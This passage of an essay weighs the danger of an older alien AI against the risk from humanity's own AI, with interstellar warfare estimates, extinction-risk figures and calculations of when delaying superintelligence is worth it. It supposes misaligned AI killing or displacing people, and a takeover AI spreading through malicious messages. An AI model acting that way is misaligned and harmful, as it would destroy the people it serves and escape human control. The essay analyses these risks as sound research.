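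Settling a region probably protects it mainly by making an attack difficult. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a 30-gram replicator can take over an empty galaxy because nobody disturbs it while it builds its first factory. In a settled galaxy, the residents could find and destroy it while it was still a small machine on an asteroid.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

Residents might not be able to stop a large, deliberate attack. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between a civilisation in Andromeda and one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years apart. Each controls the energy of its whole galaxy and has developed every useful technology. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, and more than it could hope to gain from the conquered galaxy.

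Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers several ways to attack, the most frightening of which is a laser powered by stars across the attacking galaxy. It would deliver 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and because the beam travels at the speed of light, the victims would have no warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it can hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that keep changing course at random.

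Light also spreads out as it travels. The width of the narrowest spot a laser can make is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the laser. To focus infrared light from Andromeda on a spot the size of the Earth, the laser would have to be almost 2 million kilometres wide, which is wider than the Sun. From a billion light years away, it would have to be about as wide as the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique, argues that this spreading makes both lasers and reconnaissance harder than Millidge claims. It also objects that lasers scattered across a galaxy can't coordinate their fire quickly, because no signal travels faster than light. It still accepts Millidge's conclusion as probably right.

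The attacker could instead launch solid projectiles, which can look for targets and steer as they approach. At 90% of light speed, they would reach the Milky Way about 280,000 years after the light from their launch. The defender could deflect a projectile without destroying it. Changing its sideways speed by a metre per second ten years before impact would make it miss by about 315,000 kilometres, unless it can correct its course.

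A faster projectile gives less warning. At the speed considered in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, one launched from Andromeda would arrive only four or five days after the light from its launch, and it could follow an unpredictable path. But accelerating each kilogram to that speed would take nearly 8,000 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90% of light speed.

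Only invasion ships could take territory directly, but like Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, they must carry fuel to brake, as Millidge notes in a passage quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). According to Wiblin, their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years while they slowed. Self-replicating probes that slipped past the defences would be more dangerous, because they could build weapons close to their targets. Korhonen assumes that no defence is guaranteed to work every time, so the residents would also need to find and destroy whatever got through.

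Some considerations favour the attacker. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too big to move out of the way of an attack. If so, a defender has to choose between safety and efficiency. An attacker might also be able to start a destructive chain reaction, for instance by making stars explode. Millidge accepts that his analysis would be worthless if faster-than-light travel or unlimited energy were possible. His analysis describes civilisations at the end of technological development fighting with lasers, projectiles and rockets, all of which people in the 2020s can already imagine.

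A bigger problem for a young AI is that Millidge assumes the two sides are about equally strong. He makes an exception for a civilisation that has only recently spread through its galaxy, because an attacker could destroy it with far fewer resources. Our AI would start out even weaker. At half of light speed, it would take about 150,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way, and until then it would hold only part of one galaxy. An older AI with thousands of galaxies could also sustain an attack that used more resources than it gained, if it had some other reason to attack.

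The case that building our own AI would protect us is strong if we won't meet the older AI for hundreds of millions of years and there is a limit to how far technology can advance. Building our own would help much less if the older AI arrives within a few thousand years or keeps improving forever.

### Humans who spread without superintelligence

Soares thinks that without the highest physically possible intelligence, and the technology it brings, humanity would "inevitably be overpowered". This seems about right if everyone lives on one planet. Wiblin notes that the Earth's orbit is predictable for billions of years, so a distant civilisation could aim a laser at it. He thinks humans could almost certainly put backups of their civilisation on random orbits around the Solar System within 1,000 years. That plan doesn't obviously require superintelligence.

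A humanity that went on to settle the galaxy would be harder to overpower. Soares expects that people of ordinary intelligence could do this, as long as those who dislike how their society is run can always leave and start another. He also thinks that enormous numbers of such people, cooperating well and working very slowly, could do a decent part of what a superintelligence would do to make the future good.

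If technology has a ceiling, humans might be able to defend themselves without AI, because slow thinkers can approach the ceiling too. Suppose a superintelligence needs 10,000 years to get close, and humans take 10,000 times as long. Humans would need 100 million years, which is less than the 200 million years at the low end of the waiting times in the grabby aliens model. So if the ceiling is low enough for a young AI to catch up with an old one, humans might be able to catch up without AI too.

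Humans could also use limited AI. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes building many kinds of AI, but not uncontrollable general AI or superintelligence. The permitted systems might run telescopes and factories, and aim lasers faster than any person could. Korhonen argues that a weapon for retaliation is much simpler to build than one sure to win with a first strike, so the less intelligent side may still be able to inflict serious damage on an attacker.

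Another possibility is to enhance human intelligence. Soares agrees that the outcome depends greatly on how much enhancement or AI assistance is allowed. If people could copy their minds onto computers and run them thousands of times faster, they would have something close to superintelligence. They would then face much the same problem as AI builders, because they would have to make sure the enhanced minds still cared about everyone else.

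A more intelligent opponent might still win without weapons, for example by turning settlements against each other or offering them machines that served its own purposes. Scattering people among billions of habitats protects them against lasers but may make this kind of attack easier. A ban on superintelligence would also become harder to enforce as people spread. If a settlement 1,000 light years away built a superintelligence, people on Earth would not hear about it for 1,000 years and could not stop it.

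So Soares's "inevitably" is too strong if humanity had spread through the galaxy and spent hundreds of millions of years developing its technology. It might still lose, and its chances would probably be worse than those of an equally old civilisation with an aligned superintelligence.

### Why the AI would have to be aligned

An AI that could defeat every alien would protect humanity only if it did not kill everyone itself. If it had a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned AI would kill everyone, humanity's chance of survival would be at most 50%, however well the AI could fight aliens.

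A misaligned AI would probably defend its territory just as well, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Soares imagines a time machine that keeps resetting the universe until it gets a future full of paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or feelings, but he would expect the paperclip factories in that future to be well defended, because the machine would have reset any future in which somebody destroyed them. An AI that wiped out humanity could keep aliens out of this region for billions of years. If it spared some humans, it might protect them as a side effect, but their survival would depend entirely on its goals.

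### Earth's AI as a danger to others

An AI from Earth would be the older AI to a species that arose later on another planet. Soares thinks the region at stake may be a sphere around the Earth with a radius of about 250 million light years. That sphere contains about 130,000 galaxies by Hanson and colleagues' count. An AI that filled this sphere with paperclips would kill or displace any species already living there and prevent others from evolving.

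Aligning our AI with human wishes would not necessarily prevent this. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that human settlers could stop alien species from ever appearing by using the planets where they would have evolved. They cite Berezin's proposed solution to the Fermi paradox, in which only one civilisation can exist in any region and humans will be the ones who destroy or prevent the rest.

They also give a self-interested reason for restraint, based on functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If humans decide not to harm weaker species, civilisations that reason like them will decide the same, including some that are stronger than humans. This does not protect humans from an AI that reasons differently.

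The economist James Miller has proposed warning aliens by radio that Earth may soon produce an unfriendly superintelligence. He would tell them not to run or build anything described in a signal from Earth until they have verified that no such AI is in control here. Miller would use existing equipment, such as the transmitters that communicate with space probes, and aim at distant targets such as groups of Sun-like stars in Andromeda. He thinks that nearby aliens probably know about Earth already, and that distant ones would have longer to prepare.

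Miller hopes the warning would also help humans. A misaligned AI may be able to spread fastest by sending malicious messages, so an AI that expected aliens to ignore them would gain less from taking over and might be less willing to risk it. The warning could also ask aliens to treat any AI from Earth according to how it had treated its makers, and promise that humans would do the same for alien AIs. The AI would then have a reason to let humans live well. It could not quickly find out whether anyone was listening, since a reply from Andromeda would take at least five million years.

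Critics answered that the message would almost certainly fail to reach anyone, because aliens are far away in unknown directions and a strong enough signal would take an enormous amount of energy. They also thought the money would do more good if given to poor people. A defender replied that the plan is meant to influence the AI on Earth, much as someone might shout out of a window that an intruder is in the house without knowing whether anyone can hear. But the AI would know how weak the signal was, and if it worried about alien observers, it would have the same reason to worry without a broadcast. Miller himself mentions that the proposal could make people who work on AI safety look strange, and that aliens might distrust later messages from an Earth with an aligned AI.

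A radio warning gives distant listeners more time than nearby ones to prepare for the AI's probes, which travel more slowly than radio, but no extra time to prepare for its malicious messages. If the AI began transmitting ten years after the warning, its message would arrive ten years after the warning everywhere. The AI could also keep transmitting for millions of years with the power of a star, so a species that built its first radio telescope long after the warning had passed would hear only the AI.

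## How the risk compares with the risk from our own AI

If humans build an AI to protect themselves from an older one, their own AI might kill them first. Naudé and Soares both fear the older AI, but they disagree about how soon humanity should take that risk.

### Opposite advice from the same fear

Naudé recommends speeding up AI as a precaution, because humans may need it to detect and resist aliens. He also wants fast economic growth, since he thinks humanity does not yet have the technology or energy to build an aligned superintelligence or to expand into the galaxy. He compares a civilisation that stops developing too early with Easter Island, whose society collapsed after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes. Finally, he recommends more research on the Fermi paradox, which he expects to clarify the risks from both alien AI and our own.

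The last recommendation fits badly with the first. If research could show whether older AIs are likely to exist, that would be a reason to wait for the results before doing something irreversible. Naudé also stresses that nobody has solved the alignment problem or knows how to build an "AI nanny" to contain dangerous systems in the meantime. Faster AI development would leave less time to solve either problem.

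Naudé repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), a Daily Maverick opinion piece written partly in response to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. He warns that a halt to AI development could leave humanity defenceless against an extraterrestrial AI. A permanent halt might do so, but the letter asked for a pause of at least six months. He also suggests that if humans died out without building an advanced AI, there would be no machine to bring them back, perhaps by simulating everyone who ever lived. That would require an AI with that goal, which a misaligned AI probably wouldn't have.

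Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be catastrophically bad, but he wants to delay it until people know how to align it. In 2022 he divided the work into two problems. The "easy" one is to get an advanced AI to do the single job of stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. The "hard" one is to aim an AI at much more open-ended goals, and humanity could take as long as it needed to solve that after solving the first. He knew of no more promising way to stop dangerous AI from spreading, because software is so easy to copy. So at that time, his plan for a long delay required building an advanced AI.

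He has since put more emphasis on stopping. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the same institute, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they recommend backing off from superintelligence "for the foreseeable future". They still think humanity should build it someday, after understanding it much better. They believe this is the best option for people alive today and for the long-term future, including any non-human minds in it.

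So nobody here wants to give up superintelligence permanently, but they disagree about how long to wait. The answer depends on how large each risk is and how much waiting would change it.

### How large the own-AI risk is

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Roughly ten percentage points of this come from misaligned AI, according to the summary in Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020).

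*Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* lists aliens among what Ord calls "other anthropogenic risks", along with dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments. Ord gives the whole group a chance of about 1 in 50. He makes ten recommendations about natural risks such as asteroids, though he thinks natural risks are about 200 times less likely than this group. He makes none about any risk in the group, including aliens. The post suggests he may not have seen what anyone should do about them.

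Aliens are an odd fit for the category of risks that humans cause. They belong there if people provoke an attack by sending messages or run a dangerous program they receive, but an expansion front would arrive whatever humans did. Even if aliens accounted for the category's entire 1 in 50 risk, they would be only a fifth as dangerous this century as Ord thinks AI is.

Other people's views of own-AI risk range widely:

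- Yudkowsky, whom Daily Maverick quotes, thinks the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth dies.
- Barnett, whose estimate of the danger from alien messages came up earlier, wrote in 2022 that he was inclined to expect alignment to go relatively well by default.
- *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that neither AI nor engineered pandemics are nearly as dangerous as Ord contends.

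These people are partly answering different questions. Ord's 10% is the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and it allows for the chance that nobody builds such an AI by then. Yudkowsky's statement is about what happens if somebody does. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance of disaster if it came, would agree with Ord's 10% but would answer Yudkowsky's question with 20%.

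An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to kill everyone. The forum commenter cited earlier estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to extinction about a third of the time. If that is right and Ord's 10% covers only takeovers, the chance of extinction from AI this century is about 3%.

Small differences in wording can matter even more in surveys. Naudé quotes a 2022 headline reporting that a third of scientists working on AI say it "could" cause a global disaster. Somebody can agree with this whether they think the chance is 90% or one in a thousand.

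None of these estimates is based on past frequencies, because nobody has built a superintelligence. We do have some record of natural disasters. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argues that the natural risk of extinction must be below 1% per century, because humans have survived about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. A similar argument can't put an upper limit on the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

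The risk from an older AI is also an estimate, not a measured frequency, but the two risks differ so much that precision hardly matters. The grabby aliens model gives about a one in 33 million chance that an expansion front arrives this century. Ord's estimate of the risk from our own AI is about three million times higher. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk from our own AI would still be about 33,000 times higher.

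### When a delay is worth it

Suppose that humanity could build superintelligence now, with a probability r of destroying itself, or wait T years and reduce that probability to s. While it waits, there is a chance h per year that an older AI arrives and kills everyone. Suppose also that an aligned AI would provide complete protection against an older AI as soon as it existed, which is the assumption most favourable to building AI quickly.

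The chance of survival is then 1 − r if humanity builds AI now, and (1 − h)^T × (1 − s) if it waits. As long as h × T is small, (1 − h)^T is very nearly 1 − hT, so waiting is better if

r − s > hT × (1 − s)

Since 1 − s is never more than 1, waiting is certainly better if

r − s > hT

A delay improves the odds of survival if it lowers the risk from our own AI by more than the hazard rate h times the length of the delay. If h is one in a billion per year, a two-year delay adds at most two in a billion to the risk of extinction. The six-month pause in the open letter would add one in two billion.

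The generous assumption about protection doesn't change how much exposure a delay adds. A new AI would probably need thousands of years to become strong enough to resist an older one, and humanity would be exposed for that whole time. That period would be just as long if humanity built the AI two years later, so the delay would still add only two years of exposure.

Even a person who thinks own-AI risk is only one in a million should accept a two-year delay on these grounds if it removes more than 0.2% of that risk. (There may be other reasons to refuse, since a useful AI that arrives two years later also provides two fewer years of benefits.)

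It is worth checking whether the conclusion survives much higher hazard rates:

| Chance per year that an older AI destroys humanity | Cost of a 2-year delay | Cost of a 100-year delay | Longest delay worth accepting to remove a 10% own-AI risk completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 105 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 105,000 years |
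| 1 in a thousand | 0.2% | 9.5% | 105 years |

Barnett's estimate for alien messages, a 0.1–0.2% risk over a thousand years, works out to one or two in a million per year, which puts it in the middle row. Barnett suggests a review process for possible alien signals, so that a dangerous one would not immediately become public. This would be a much cheaper way to lower the risk than hurrying to build superintelligence.

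The bottom row's hazard rate of one in a thousand per year is hard to believe. If it had applied since people invented writing, about 5,000 years ago, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting until now. This doesn't rule out a danger that began only recently, for instance with radio, since humanity would have had an 88% chance of surviving until today if the danger had begun in 1900. Even at this rate, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from our own AI from 10% to 9.7%.

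If Ord's entire 1 in 50 came from aliens, the hazard rate would be about 1 in 5,000 per year, which is between the middle and bottom rows. A two-year delay would then add 0.04 percentage points of extinction risk.

Under the rule, humanity should also stop waiting once another year would add more risk than it removes. If own-AI risk starts at 10% and halves with every 20 years of research, humanity should wait about 430 years at a hazard rate of one in a billion per year, about 240 years at one in a million, and about 37 years at one in a thousand. This millionfold rise in the hazard rate cuts the best waiting time only by a factor of about twelve, because the early decades of research remove much more risk than the later ones. These figures assume steady progress, which is not guaranteed.

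Delay could also increase the risk from our own AI. If the most careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on, s might be higher than r, and the delay would then be a mistake even if there were no aliens. People who argue about pausing AI mostly disagree about whether a delay would raise or lower this risk, and estimating the distance to the nearest expanding civilisation won't resolve that.

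Finally, the rule assumes that building superintelligence makes an attack by an older AI less dangerous. If a hidden machine in the Solar System is waiting to stop the first superintelligence, a delay would reduce both risks.

### Other dangers during the wait

An older AI is only one of the things that could destroy humanity while we wait to build superintelligence. If aligned superintelligence would also protect people from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, h should include those risks too.

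Without AI's ten percentage points, Ord's one-in-six estimate falls to nearly 7% per century, or about 0.07% per year. That is roughly 700,000 times the one-in-a-billion annual risk from an older AI. On these figures, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from our own AI by at least about 0.14 percentage points. With the same imaginary research programme, which halves the risk from our own AI every 20 years, the best time to build would be after about 47 years instead of 430.

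This is a far better argument for haste than any involving aliens. A weakness is that it counts the end of every other danger as a benefit of superintelligence. AI might make some of those dangers worse, for example by helping people design pathogens. People could also reduce many of them without superintelligence, by improving disease surveillance or cutting the number of nuclear weapons.

If humanity never builds superintelligence, these other dangers are much more urgent than meeting an older AI in 500 million years. Ord puts the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. At that rate, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the next million years and practically no chance of surviving 500 million. Humanity's survival so far is not enough to establish Ord's figure, because even at ten times the risk, humans would have had about a 14% chance of getting through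 2,000 centuries.

The risks that humans create are a much nearer threat than the brightening Sun. If Ord's 7% per century for everything except AI continued unchanged, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another thousand years and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten thousand. Ord calls the present situation unsustainable and doesn't expect it to continue. But for humanity to have an even chance of surviving 500 million years, the total risk from everything except AI would have to fall to about 1 in 7 million per century, half a million times lower than his estimate for this century.

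Soares is more optimistic than these numbers suggest, although he says a lot depends on whether people develop the means to prevent their own destruction in time. If they don't, they will be gone long before the older AI arrives. If they do, they will probably live around many stars and have become very good at dealing with threats, which would also help them against the older AI. A meeting between an AI from another galaxy and people much like us, still on one planet, is one of the less likely possibilities, though the argument against refusing to build AI usually assumes it.

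### Giving up superintelligence for good

Delaying AI is very different from never building it, because even a tiny hazard rate adds up over an unlimited time. Soares's table is the most detailed attempt to estimate the value of never building it. He sorts possible futures into seven groups, from "strong utopia" through "pretty good" to "strong dystopia", and gives odds for each.

He puts the chance of a "pretty good" or better future at 13 in 33, or about 39%, if humanity never builds superintelligence, and at close to zero if humans build a misaligned AI. He has the same reservations about these estimates as about his 80%.

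In Soares's table, at least 19 of the 39 percentage points for good futures, or almost half, come from futures in which aliens or an alien AI have taken over, because he gives humanity only a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe. He guesses that a universe run by a randomly chosen evolved species would on average be much better than an empty one, and that cruel species with feelings of their own are fairly rare.

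Someone who cared only about getting a future at least that good could use these odds to compare never building superintelligence with building it today. Soares defines the good case as one in which humans solve every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want, so that case should almost always count as a success. Building it would then be better only if the chance of alignment were higher than about 39%. Soares says he is pessimistic about humanity's odds of solving alignment, so by his own figures, never building superintelligence could be better on this measure than building it now.

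He wouldn't accept that conclusion, because the measure gives a pretty good future the same value as the best possible one. He expects a future without superintelligence to be "orders of magnitude worse" than one with a fully aligned superintelligence. Suppose an aligned AI would produce a future worth 100 times as much as a typical "pretty good" one, and anything below "pretty good" is worth nothing. Building is then better than abstaining if the chance of alignment exceeds about 0.4%. The factor of 100 is invented, but any large factor has a similar effect.

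Soares therefore thinks extinction is only part of what is wrong with permanent abstention. Even if no aliens ever came, he would regret the abstention because people would never find out how good things could have been. He also suspects, without much confidence, that a small amount of "poorly-implemented fun" for humans would be better than a universe arranged to suit an alien ant queen.

Someone who gives less weight to vast futures may reasonably prefer the safer option, and no fact about aliens would prove them wrong.

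However, humanity could also build superintelligence later. Suppose the chance of alignment is 10% now and would be 90% after 200 years of work. At a hazard rate of one in a billion per year, waiting 200 years carries a one-in-five-million risk of extinction from an older AI. Waiting is far better than building now or never building, by both the coarse measure and Soares's own. If humanity is still not ready after 200 years, it can wait longer. The danger from an older AI is hardly a reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence, though it is a reason to keep the ban reversible.

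A ban might be hard to reverse. A government that enforced one for centuries would need a great deal of power over what people do with computers, and it might not want to give that power up. Soares lists a stable totalitarian regime among the ways a humanity without superintelligence could permanently cripple itself. He relies on the freedom to leave and found new societies to prevent this, but that freedom would also make the ban less likely to hold.

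Very few people propose a permanent ban. Soares wrote in 2022 that not many people were advocating one, and he discussed the idea to explain why aligned superintelligence is worth having.

### What a year of delay is worth

Another argument for haste is based on the size of the future instead of the danger. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, each star could power 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts about a century, humanity loses 10^38 potential lives for every century of delay.

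People who doubt that computers can have experiences can use his more cautious figure instead. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put safety before speed, even though the 10^38 looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Naudé quotes the number as part of the moral case for expanding into the galaxy but does not mention this conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now will change the timing of settlement by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and so does a 1% chance of extinction beforehand. Bostrom therefore estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million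 years.

At that exchange rate, a year of delay is as bad as a one in a billion chance of extinction, which equals the illustrative yearly hazard rate for an older AI. If we add the two, a two-year delay is as bad as about a four in a billion chance of extinction instead of two in a billion. This makes no practical difference to the comparison with the risk from our own AI.

Competition with aliens could slightly increase the losses from delay. Bostrom limits his calculation to one supercluster because, in a larger region, we can be less sure that much of the space will still be unsettled by the time humans could reach it. But humans would lose very little territory even by delaying 10,000 years, as the earlier example of two AIs expanding towards each other showed.

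Bostrom's conclusion is different for people who care mainly about those who already exist or will exist anyway, and who don't count it as a loss if other people are never born. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by about 40 years on average in his estimate. If advanced technology could stop ageing within a few decades, they would have a strong reason to want it soon, because everyone who dies during a delay misses the benefit. Bostrom says they have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

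Counting the people who would die during a delay, as well as the risk of extinction, can change the balance considerably. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If an aligned AI would have saved all of them, a two-year delay must lower the risk from our own AI by about 1.5 percentage points before existing people gain from it. That is several million times the reduction needed to offset the added risk from an older AI. Someone alive today could have a serious reason to want superintelligence quickly because it might let them live longer, but not because of an older AI, whose expansion front will almost certainly not arrive within an ordinary lifetime.
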